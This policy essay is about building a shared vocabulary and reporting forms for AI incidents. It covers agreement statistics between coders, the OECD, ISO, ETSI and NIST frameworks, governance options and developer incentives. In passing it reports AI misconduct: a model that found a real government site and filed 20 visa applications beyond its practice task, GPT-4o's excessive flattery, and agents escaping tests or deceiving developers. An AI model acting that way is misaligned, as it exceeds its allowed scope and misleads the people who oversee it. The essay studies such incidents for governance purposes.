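The Swedish mapping trial shows how much chance can inflate agreement. Vikström and colleagues had two coders, a family doctor and a specialist in health informatics, independently link 972 diagnostic categories to SNOMED CT concepts. Each coder also rated every link as a complete or partial match, and their ratings agreed 89% of the time. The first coder rated about 87% of links as complete and the second about 88%. If they had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "complete" for 76.6% of links (0.87 × 0.88) and "partial" for 1.6% (0.13 × 0.12), for a total agreement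 of about 78%.

Cohen's kappa, a measure for two coders, gives credit only for agreement beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.89 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.50

The trial reported 0.49, and rounding presumably explains the difference. The coders chose the same concept for 77% of the categories, a rate that neither figure measures.

Krippendorff's alpha is similar but works with disagreement:

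alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − (0.11 ÷ 0.22) = 0.50

It can handle more than two coders, and coders who skip some items. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative number means worse than chance.

People disagree about what counts as a good score. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains Krippendorff's convention, which is to draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. On Landis and Koch's more lenient scale, anything above about 0.6 is "substantial". An alpha of 0.65 is therefore substantial by Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's convention. The stricter convention seems right for codes that could decide whether a company has to file a report.

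### The ASSESS CT experiment

The European project ASSESS CT tested whether SNOMED CT was suitable for health records across the EU. Its researchers collected 60 extracts from medical documents in six languages, each 400 to 600 characters long, and had each one translated into the other five. They recruited at least two annotators per language, all doctors or final-year medical students, and trained them with a written guideline and webinars.

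The annotators divided each text into meaningful segments and gave each segment the fewest codes that captured its meaning. They chose from about 240,000 SNOMED CT concepts. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 depending on how the researchers defined a match, so even the highest value was well below 0.8.

To find out why, Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues compared the two English annotators' work on 20 of the extracts with a reference version by two coding experts. Both annotators matched the reference in 50 of the 231 segments (21.6%), only one did in 89, and neither did in 92.

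The 21.6% is stricter than ordinary agreement because it counts only segments where both annotators' codes were identical to the reference. The annotators also agreed with each other in 17 of the 92 segments where neither matched the reference, so they agreed on 67 segments in total, or 29%. Agreement between two people doesn't guarantee that they are right, since in the experts' opinion both annotators were wrong in those 17 segments.

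The researchers then sorted the disagreements by cause. A segment could have more than one.

| Cause | Times counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | An annotator took "MVT", here short for three cancer drugs, to mean multivitamins |
| Gaps in the guideline | 38 | No rule said whether "blood pressure" was a finding or something to be observed |
| SNOMED CT's structure | 22 | "Malignant lymphoma" exists both as a disease and as an abnormality of tissue |
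| Confusing synonyms | 22 | "Worried" has the synonym "anxious cognitions", but "anxiety" is a separate concept |
| Language | 9 | "Artery" referred to a particular artery named earlier in the sentence |

Most of the disagreements came from carelessness, such as typing and copying errors. But the researchers never asked the annotators why they had chosen a code, and the category "human issues" includes problems that better software could prevent. For example, the search tool didn't find "chronic intractable pain" when someone typed "intractable pain" without an asterisk. The researchers attributed this to annotators not using the tool as they had been taught, but it could also be seen as a flaw in the tool's design.

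SNOMED CT's formal definitions would not have settled any of the disagreements in this experiment, although they sometimes let software work out that two different sets of codes mean the same thing.

### Professionals, browsers and newer evidence

Professional coders have not done much better. In 2007 Andrews, Richesson and Krischer published a test in which three coding companies assigned SNOMED CT concepts to questions from medical research forms. According to *CUILESS2016*, all three companies agreed on 33% of the questions, and the closest two on 44%. The test compared only the core concept in each question, not any modifiers, which should have made agreement easier. In *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts* (2008), Andrews, Patrick and colleagues then used software to look for differing codes that were logically equivalent, but the data still weren't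 acceptably comparable.

Search software can affect which codes people choose even when the vocabulary stays the same. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues cite a study by Chiang and colleagues in which three doctors coded with two SNOMED CT browsers. All three agreed in 44% of cases with one browser and 53% with the other.

A more recent British test had better results. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) gave two rheumatologists a coding guideline and lists of diagnoses from 100 hospital letters. On the 291 lines that both doctors received, they chose identical codes in 73% of the cases compared. The figure was 82% when a line contained one diagnosis but only 8% when it contained several.

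Many of the differences were small. In 95% of cases the doctors' codes were within three steps of each other in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. A panel of clinicians judged 98% of the doctors' codes good or acceptable. But the panel rejected "disorder of colon" as too vague a code for "mild colitis", even though it is only one step up the hierarchy.

These studies are small, and several had only two coders, so one careless person could have lowered the result a lot. They also used different material and different definitions of a match, so it is unsafe to average their results or rank the coders. Nor do they provide an error rate for SNOMED CT in hospitals, because a doctor who has just examined a patient knows more than an annotator with a 500-character extract. They do show that medical training and a shared vocabulary aren't enough to make people choose the same codes. Researchers found this with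 students, specialists and professional coders, over almost two decades.

### What raises agreement

Clearer rules help. The Swedish coders worked through their categories in three random batches and agreed on new rules after each of the first two. They chose the same concept for 69% of the categories in the first batch and 83% in the third. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, and the gain from the second batch to the third wasn't statistically significant, so further rules might not have achieved much.

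Rules also can't make up for a badly worded category. In ICD-10's chapter on contacts with health services, the two coders chose the same concept only 23% of the time. One category there is "Person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", which could describe either a person or a visit.

Suggesting codes seems to help more, at least with free text. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) had six final-year medical students code items with the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of vocabularies that includes SNOMED CT. Halfway through, the students had an hour's training with a tool that suggested codes other experts had given to similar text. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.19 to 0.43 for the free-text entry criteria of clinical trials, and from 0.50 to 0.62 for structured forms.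 The students took no longer over each item.

The tool apparently worked mainly by steering students towards single codes. Before the training, every student coding a trial criterion used a single code for 20 of 142 criteria, compared with 67 of 150 afterwards. After the training, alpha was 0.78 for single codes but still 0.16 when students combined several codes. There was no control group, so the training may explain some of the improvement. A suggestion tool also makes people more consistent even when its suggestion is wrong, so later coders could all copy an early expert's mistake.

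An AI vocabulary should therefore offer a ready-made concept for each common event instead of expecting people to build one. People could still record the event, the harm and the stolen asset in separate fields, because they would make only one choice at a time.

The evidence for giving people a smaller subset of codes is less direct, since none of these researchers compared a short list with the full vocabulary. The British doctors had to code only clinical findings, so they couldn't disagree about whether "blood pressure" was a finding or an observation. That restriction may be one reason they did better than the ASSESS CT annotators. But they still had over 100,000 concepts to choose from, which suggests removing overlapping choices matters more than having a short list.

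### Agreement on AI incidents

There is very little published evidence on how consistently people apply the CSET, GMF or MIT taxonomies to AI incidents. By 2024, annotators had given CSET labels to 214 incidents in the AI Incident Database and GMF labels to 188. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, written by the database's editors, reports that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET annotators but didn't remove it. It attributes the remaining variation partly to annotators' different cultures and personal experiences. It gives no kappa or alpha for either taxonomy.

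*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* encourages GMF annotators to look at how others labelled similar incidents when a report contains few technical details. That is sensible in daily work, but if annotators did it during a test of agreement, they would appear to agree more than they really do.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). In a pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm, weighted to give partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and 0.56 for level of risk under the EU's AI Act. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the severity scale is based on CSET's harm taxonomy, so 0.31 is also the nearest available figure for CSET, although it measures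 agreement on how serious each kind of harm was rather than on which CSET category to choose. For MIT's own causal and domain taxonomies, the pilot counted exact matches without correcting for chance.

The pilot also tested eight language models against the labels the two reviewers settled on after discussion. On severity, several models agreed with those labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

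That result is less impressive than it sounds. The team wrote the clarifications after seeing the model's mistakes on the same ten incidents, so it plans to test them on other incidents. An agreed label is probably easier to match than one person's first answer. A model could also beat 0.31 and still be wrong quite often.

Other researchers have measured agreement on related tasks. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a model whether database entries fitted a precisely worded question, for example about chatbots and self-harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined whether passages in company documents acknowledged any AI risk. Jiao and colleagues had two people use the researchers' own taxonomy to classify incidents involving children, and measured agreement on 150 of them. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four technical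 causes.

| Source | What coders had to decide | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Severity of harm | 0.31 | Several models at or above 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk level under the AI Act | 0.56 | Below 0 for four of eight models at first |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an entry fits a question on self-driving vehicles and injury | 0.56 | 0.69 |
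| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an entry fits a question on chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| *Unmitigated?* | Whether a passage acknowledges an AI risk | 0.43–0.72 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm to children | 0.73 | Not measured |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 0.67 | Not measured |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Technical cause, from four | 0.89 | Not measured |

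Only the engineers reached agreement above 0.8. They had a short list of codes and a rulebook that colleagues had already revised after a trial run, and they presumably knew the systems well. But the test covered only 31 incidents, and their true agreement could plausibly be as low as 0.75. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports agreement of 0.89 to 0.93 for symptoms, causes and repairs, but its researchers labelled the incidents several times and kept the best result.

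Perfect agreement scores are also suspect. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 because its author and an engineer the author knew agreed on all 20 incidents. Two coders who disagree on average about one incident in ten would still have a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20 (0.9 to the power of 20).

Jiao and colleagues found the least agreement on categories that were open to argument, such as improper use and malicious use. The same would probably happen with "deception" and "loss of control".

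In Mengesha and colleagues' test and in *Unmitigated?*, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, perhaps because a model tends to give the answer most people would give, while each person has a few unusual opinions. Both tests were small, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that one case of perfect agreement between the model and a person may mean the person had seen the model's answers. But the results are good enough to let models do a first round of coding.

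Models also need checking for consistency. In the MIT pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when the team repeated a question, but Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so only 69% of the time. Using several models can show which reports are hard to classify. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on the category of 6,639 incidents and flagged those on which they couldn't agree. People could then read the flagged reports. They should also read a sample of the others, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

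### A test before the vocabulary becomes compulsory

Governments shouldn't make an AI vocabulary compulsory until people have shown that they can use it consistently. The vocabulary's owner could test this with about 200 incident reports that nobody used when writing the definitions. The sample should include near misses, reports with missing facts and reports that describe several events, because easy cases alone would inflate the agreement score.

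The coders should be developers' staff, regulators and database editors from several countries, because these are the kinds of people who would do the work later. Eight would be a reasonable number. Each would work alone, with the real form and search tool. A separate panel would write reference answers without seeing the coders' answers, to catch wrong codes that all the coders agreed on. At ten minutes a report, the eight coders would need a total of about 270 hours, much less than it would take to recode years of records.

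The owner should publish alpha for each field separately, since in a combined figure, high agreement on an easy field such as the date could hide low agreement on the type of event. Any field used to decide whether a company must report should have an alpha above 0.8 even at the lower end of its margin of error. Fields used only for research could pass at 0.67.

That margin depends on the number of reports. Suppose two coders score a kappa of 0.90 on a yes-or-no question where about half the answers are yes. With 200 reports, the margin is roughly 0.06 either way, so they would pass. With ten reports, as in the MIT pilot, it is about 0.27, and the same score would prove very little. The test also needs extra examples of rare events, such as thefts of model weights, because otherwise it might contain only one or two.

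Suppose one report describes an intruder who reached a server holding a model's weights, and the logs for that night are missing. Half the coders record unauthorised access (the invented concept 1039008) and half record unauthorised copying (1040005). The owner could add a rule to record copying only if there is evidence that somebody made a copy. It would then have to repeat the test with new reports, because coders who had discussed the old ones would already know the answers.

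Coders may keep disagreeing about some concepts however often the owner rewrites them. If they couldn't agree on "deception", the owner could ask them to record what the model did, such as giving its developer a false account of its actions, and leave the legal conclusion to the regulator. If they disagreed about two narrow concepts but agreed on the broader one above them, the owner could publish statistics only for the broader one.

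Language models should take the same test, with their instructions fixed beforehand. A model would pass if it matched the panel's answers at least as well as the human coders did and gave the same answers when the test was repeated. It would have to retake the test after each update, because otherwise a change in the model could be mistaken for a change in the number of incidents.

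## Bodies and formats that could carry a shared AI vocabulary

A shared AI vocabulary might not need a new organisation to own it. Governments, standards bodies and developers already work together on AI incidents in several places. So far they have mostly produced shared forms that list the fields reporters should fill in. A shared vocabulary would also set which terms reporters may use in those fields and what the terms mean.

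In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), the director of the AI Incident Database, counted more than 100 organisations that do related work, including about 23 that collect incident reports and 19 that share security warnings within an industry. Only a few have enough standing with governments or leading developers to maintain a vocabulary for all of them.

### The OECD's form

The OECD's common reporting framework is the natural place to start, because two standards bodies have since built on it. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain that the OECD collected 88 possible fields from four sources: its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its news monitor and the AI Incident Database. It kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Of the resulting 29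 fields, seven are compulsory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. This helps members of the public, who may not know these details, to file reports, but it can be harder to tell whether two reports describe the same event when the details are missing.

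An OECD article, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, describes a woman who gave €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated images and videos to pose as Brad Pitt. On the form, she could choose "overreliance and intentional misuse" for the system's role, "economic/property" and "psychological" for the harm, and "content generation" for the system's task. She would write the rest of the story in the description, in her own words.

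The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group within the OECD, approved the framework in December 2024. Member governments fund the OECD, but none has to use the form. A country may add questions or make more fields compulsory, and anyone may adapt the form if they credit the OECD. But Perset and colleagues set out no procedure for issuing new versions and no way to mark a field or value as local. An authority that received a report from another country might therefore be unable to tell which parts of the report match its own form.

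### The ISO and ETSI versions

In spring 2025 the OECD asked a joint committee of two global standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, to turn the OECD's framework into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents* describes the original proposal, which kept the OECD's title. The committee has since chosen a narrower title, ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*.

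Garris, the project's editor, told a US workshop in May 2026 that the working draft had 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD's form (*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*). The draft still faces several rounds of comments and votes before its target publication date of October 2027. It won't cover who must report an incident, when or to whom, or who should run a reporting system. Leaving these questions to others should make agreement easier.

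The ISO draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, not incidents. The committee also wants to stay compatible with the OECD's form, where "hazard" is one of the levels of severity. A near miss could therefore be recorded as an incident under ISO's definition but given the severity level "hazard", which means it wasn't an incident under the OECD's definition.

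National standards bodies consult their own experts and then cast one vote each on ISO drafts. DIN's *Reporting for AI incidents* names the German committee that follows this project. Company employees can sit on such committees, so developers have some influence without a vote. China votes in ISO but isn't a member of the OECD, which gives ISO a considerable advantage for a vocabulary that needs Chinese reports. Subscriptions from national bodies and sales of standards pay for ISO's work. Companies can ignore an ISO standard unless a law or contract requires it.

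ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, which would be far too slow for a list of AI failures. But for currency codes, it has appointed a maintenance agency that can add a new currency without waiting for a new edition of the standard. ISO could do the same for AI incidents, with a stable standard for the form and a separate organisation to update the terms.

ETSI, a European standards body, moved faster and published two specifications in March 2026. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory where anyone who runs an incident database or publishes a reporting format can list its name, address and contact details in a standard record. Anyone else can copy the list, and no central owner approves the entries. The directory would help people find incident records but wouldn't make them comparable.

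The form itself is in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). It consists of the OECD's 29 fields and a compulsory version number, so a recipient can check which edition the sender used. That is a real improvement, though the first edition has faults:

- The text gives the starting version as 1.0.0, but the machine-readable format gives it as 1.0.1.
- Part 1 defines a unique identifier for each incident, but the form has no field for it.
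- The list of tasks leaves out "content generation", so the woman in the Brad Pitt case would have to type it in.
- The machine-readable format lacks some commas, so software would reject it as printed.

ETSI can easily correct all of these. Its members, which include companies, public bodies and universities, pay its costs, and the larger contributors have more votes. The specifications are voluntary, though ETSI notes that the European Commission has a substantial interest in such a format because the AI Act requires incident reports. Reporters can add their own words to most of the lists, but the form doesn't show who else uses a word or what they mean by it. ETSI plans a third part for security incidents. It has also told the International Telecommunication Union's security group about the project, according to an ETSI notice (2025).

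### Definitions from NIST

NIST, the US standards institute, has focused more on definitions than on forms. It listed definitions and a taxonomy among the topics for its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a paper by two NIST staff members, proposes dividing incidents into two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model. In an AI-induced incident, the misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

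Five months later, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA introduced another term. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into acting, because someone had instructed the agent.

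The new term fills a gap in the May categories. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. It would probably have fitted neither May category, since nobody attacked the model and it apparently did no harm.

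NIST's terms are also changing for reasons unrelated to incidents. The May workshop was about "AI incident management", but NIST's November report on it uses "SI incident management", because US agencies now write "super intelligence". A vocabulary that gives each concept a permanent number could change a term like this without affecting old records, as SNOMED CT did when COVID-19 got its name.

The US government controls and funds NIST's guidance. The October practices are voluntary and have a version number, 1.0, but no rules for local additions. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put an official in charge of designing the process. If that process used NIST's terms, American developers would have a strong reason to learn them. Other countries could adopt the terms, but they would have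 no vote on later changes.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023 as an industry non-profit funded by its member companies. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information the forum handles: weaknesses in models, threats to models, and "capabilities of concern", such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

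The forum is therefore better placed than the OECD, ISO or ETSI to work on terms for dangerous capabilities. Those three bodies' forms are for reporting events. A reporter could perhaps enter a worrying test result as a hazard, but the OECD's and ETSI's forms have no fields for the test conditions, such as who the model was helping and what tools it had.

The forum has deliberately kept a smaller role on incidents. It takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it warns governments against designing information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The warning is sensible, because companies would share less if every exchange could start a legal deadline. But because the forum stays out of mandatory reporting, its role would have to change considerably before regulators could rely on it for their vocabulary.

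Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI institutes in November 2024. Each government pays for its own institute, and the network can't bind its members. They have mainly worked together on testing models, including in the ten-language exercise described earlier, and have no common incident form. At least one member, Japan's institute, has its own guide to incident response, which Raunak and Cihon list. The network would be a weak owner for a vocabulary but a good place to try one out, because its members have already seen people and models grade the same material differently.

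### What people may write under "severity"

The OECD's and ETSI's forms both require a severity level, but their options differ. The OECD offers five levels (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster) as well as "other". ETSI's list omits "disaster" and includes "incident" twice. A reporter could type "disaster" as free text, but the machine-readable version of ETSI's list doesn't allow this.

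Correcting the list alone wouldn't make the answers comparable. Both forms let a reporter choose more than one level, so a single report could be both a hazard and a serious incident. The levels also depend on words that people may interpret differently. ETSI's definition of a serious incident, which follows the AI Act, includes "serious harm to property" but gives no amount. One person might call the loss of €830,000 an incident and another a serious incident, without either breaking a rule. The two reviewers in MIT's pilot used a more detailed scale and still agreed poorly on severity.

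NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale for future work and tell developers to set up their own scores. If each developer did that, "level 3" could mean a harmless escape from a test at one company and a break-in at another. A shared vocabulary would need to define each level, with amounts where possible and examples of cases on either side of its boundary.

The forms provide even less for recording what happened. Neither the OECD's nor ETSI's has a coded field for the kind of event, so someone reporting a theft of model weights could describe it only in free text. ISO's draft may have the same gap, since Garris describes its section on the incident as being about harm. The OECD's analysts evidently needed such categories, because *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media and cyberattacks, neither of which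 is an option on the OECD's form.

Two more fields, one for the event's code and one for the vocabulary's version, could link any of these forms to a vocabulary. In the invented example of stolen weights, the code field would contain 1040005. ISO's committee still has time to add both fields.

### How the candidates compare with SNOMED International

The table rates the six candidates on functions that SNOMED International performs for SNOMED CT. The ratings are rough judgements based on the documents and activities described above. "Partly" can mean anything from a few definitions to a fairly complete set.

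| Function | OECD | ISO/IEC | ETSI | NIST | FMF | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines terms | Partly | Partly, in draft | Partly, mostly from the OECD | Partly | Broad headings | No |
| Gives each term a permanent number | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Publishes numbered or dated versions | No | Yes, as editions | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Links retired terms to replacements | No | No | No | No | No | No |
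| Controls local additions | Allows them | Not yet clear | Allows free text | No | No | No |
| Links its terms to other standards | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Gives members control of decisions | Yes, governments | Yes, national bodies | Yes, mixed membership | No | Yes, companies | Unclear |

No candidate gives terms permanent numbers or tracks retired terms, so old records would become hard to interpret once a list changed. Cybersecurity shows that both practices can work outside medicine. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, points to the field's unique identifiers for known vulnerabilities and its standard vocabularies as a model for AI.

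ISO comes closest to performing the other functions, and its editor has already compared the draft with the AI Act, California's SB 53 and several systems for reporting medical and security problems. But a committee that meets to approve editions isn't equipped to answer requests for new terms every week. The most promising arrangement is probably for ISO to finish the form and a small permanent organisation to maintain the vocabulary. NIST and the Frontier Model Forum could propose terms to that organisation, and the institutes' network could test whether people use them consistently.

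### States, developers or both

The new organisation would need members, and there are three obvious designs for its membership. Suppose it costs $3 million a year, less than a quarter of SNOMED International's income, and 30 countries and six leading developers are interested in joining.

If only states could join, as in SNOMED International, each would have one vote and pay according to the size of its economy, with an average fee of $100,000. No company could vote on a definition that it might later break. Governments would still have conflicts of interest. A country with a leading developer might want to define "loss of control" narrowly, but it would need 15 other countries to agree. The main weakness of this design is that officials might not know enough to define terms that match what happens inside a company.

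A body with only developers as members would have that knowledge and could start almost at once. Each of the six would pay $500,000, which is little for companies their size, and any four could approve a term. But they would be defining the terms that regulators and courts use to judge them. McGregor notes that the records companies need to improve their products are also evidence of product liability, which makes data on accidents and malfunctions politically difficult to collect. Developers might therefore choose vague terms without meaning to deceive anyone. Regulators could reasonably refuse to use the vocabulary, and developers outside the group, including Chinese ones, would have no say in it.

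If governments and developers could both join, the balance of power between them would depend on the voting rules. ETSI's method, which gives larger contributors more votes, would be risky. If the six developers paid half the budget and votes were proportional to fees, they would have half the votes and need only one government's support to win. With one vote per member, they would have six votes out of 36, and the governments could easily outvote them every time. Requiring a majority in each group would protect both sides, but any three developers could then block a term.

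A better compromise would let developers delay a decision but not prevent it. Governments would vote on definitions after hearing from an expert group in which developers had guaranteed seats. If most of the developers objected to a term, they could demand a written answer and a second vote within, say, 60 days. The governments could still approve the term, but they would have to explain why they had rejected the objection.

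The six developers could fund a quarter of the budget, at $125,000 each, without having a vote. Each would pay about 4% of the total, so the organisation could survive if one of them stopped paying in protest. They would have some reason to pay, since a common vocabulary could save them from describing the same incident differently for every regulator.

The expert group would need its own rule on conflicts of interest. When an incident prompts a change to a term, employees of the company involved should give evidence about what happened but take no part in recommending the new wording. Officials from that company's home country should declare the connection but still take part. So many leading developers are based in the US that, if these officials were excluded, US officials would miss most of the important decisions.

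## Whether competing developers and regulators would keep to one vocabulary

SNOMED CT is a poor guide to whether AI developers would use a shared vocabulary honestly, or at all. Governments own the medical vocabulary and software vendors follow it, whereas AI developers coin many of the terms in their field and have most of the evidence. A doctor who records a heart attack doesn't admit to having caused it, but a developer that records "loss of control" may be describing its own failure to a regulator that can fine it, and may hold the only logs.

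Many countries pay hospitals according to diagnosis groups based on ICD codes, and auditors regularly find patients whose codes make them look sicker than they were. This distortion tends to affect the codes that determine payment, so in AI it would probably affect the codes that determine whether a report is due.

### Why developers might prefer different words

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer that reported a theft of model weights 30 days late could have owed up to $30 million.

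Liability gives developers another reason to choose their words carefully. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill published in December, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If an agent broke out of a test and into another company's servers, the developer could record that the agent acted without instructions or that an employee set up the test badly. Both might be true, but the first would be much more useful to the other company in a liability claim under the bill.

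*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and dams. It found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the two goals often need opposite designs. People are less willing to volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both could require separate systems.

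Separate systems for confidential and official reports would make a shared vocabulary more useful, because analysts could match reports across the two. But developers would also be more nervous about the vocabulary, because a company that had written "loss of control" in a confidential report would find it hard to write "software fault" in the official one.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to reject common terms. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep an agent's written reasoning, its standing instructions and details of the software that connects it to its tools, and give them to investigators on request. Companies may well resist that, but a code for the kind of event reveals far less. However, outsiders can't check that the code is correct without seeing those records.

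Sometimes even the developer can't be sure which code is right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. A developer could honestly choose any of several codes for a cause like that, and would probably choose the least embarrassing one.

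Developers can adjust capability thresholds to suit themselves more easily than incident terms, because they write their own thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have required large developers to publish their thresholds and to justify any significant change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. But developers would still have written the thresholds, and a company could have worded one so that its next model fell just below it.

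There is no public proof that any developer has done this deliberately. Anthropic's revisions to its threshold for automated AI research ruled out some interpretations under which the company might have met the threshold sooner, but Anthropic told investors in November that it had met it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)* proposes that the US government set the levels instead, using a common hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. That seems optimistic given that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on how far to rely on perplexity, which is much simpler to define.

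Developers can also influence definitions while legislators are still writing them. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would have applied only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Those figures nearly match California's definition of a catastrophe, so Anthropic seems to have borrowed that threshold.

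Regulators may be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the US still had no settled definition of a reportable one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. Developers will need names for new kinds of failure long before then, and each will make up its own.

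### What pushes them towards the same words

Reporting one event to many authorities is a nuisance, and a developer could eventually have to report to six. If thieves used stolen model weights to injure someone, the developer might have to tell California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office. A federal law could add the Commerce Department, and Hoefer reports that the White House task force on AI is planning another process under an official at the Department of War.

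With shared codes, the developer could classify the event once and have software fill in the six forms. This would save little staff time at a company with two or three serious incidents a year. Consistency would probably matter more, because a plaintiff's lawyer could exploit six slightly different accounts of the same theft.

Governments can also require their contractors to use the codes. Wei and Heim note that White House memoranda in 2024 required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. Contracts could specify the vocabulary for those reports without a new law. Government money also helped SNOMED CT spread in the US. From 2014, health record software had to be able to list patients' problems in SNOMED CT to be certified, and doctors needed certified software to earn federal incentive payments.

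Copying existing definitions saves legislators work. New York and Illinois took California's definition of a critical safety incident, and the drafters of federal bills evidently consulted it too. The first federal attempt was a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds its reporting duties similar to those of California and New York, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies several differences in the definitions. About seven weeks later, House members introduced part of the draft, reworded, as the FRONTIER Act.

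| | California's law and its copies | Great American AI Act, draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must theft of weights or loss of control cause death or injury? | Yes | No | No |
| Does a model's deception of its developer count? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must a catastrophe come from a single incident? | Yes | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act returned to the states' wording on two of the three points. It also kept an improvement from the draft, since it would have covered thefts of model weights even when they hurt nobody. Copying a text therefore doesn't have to preserve all its faults.

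CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. But that consensus is about what companies must publish, and two companies' frameworks can still use the same word differently.

### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was the most explicit about which events developers would have to report. It listed the same four kinds of event as California's law, but it would have required developers to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

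Removing the requirement for injury makes the definition of "loss of control" far more important. Under California's law, a developer can ignore most borderline cases because nobody was hurt. Under the July bill, it would have had to decide whether an agent was out of control if it kept going for a minute after a command to stop. The bill's list of definitions did not include "loss of control".

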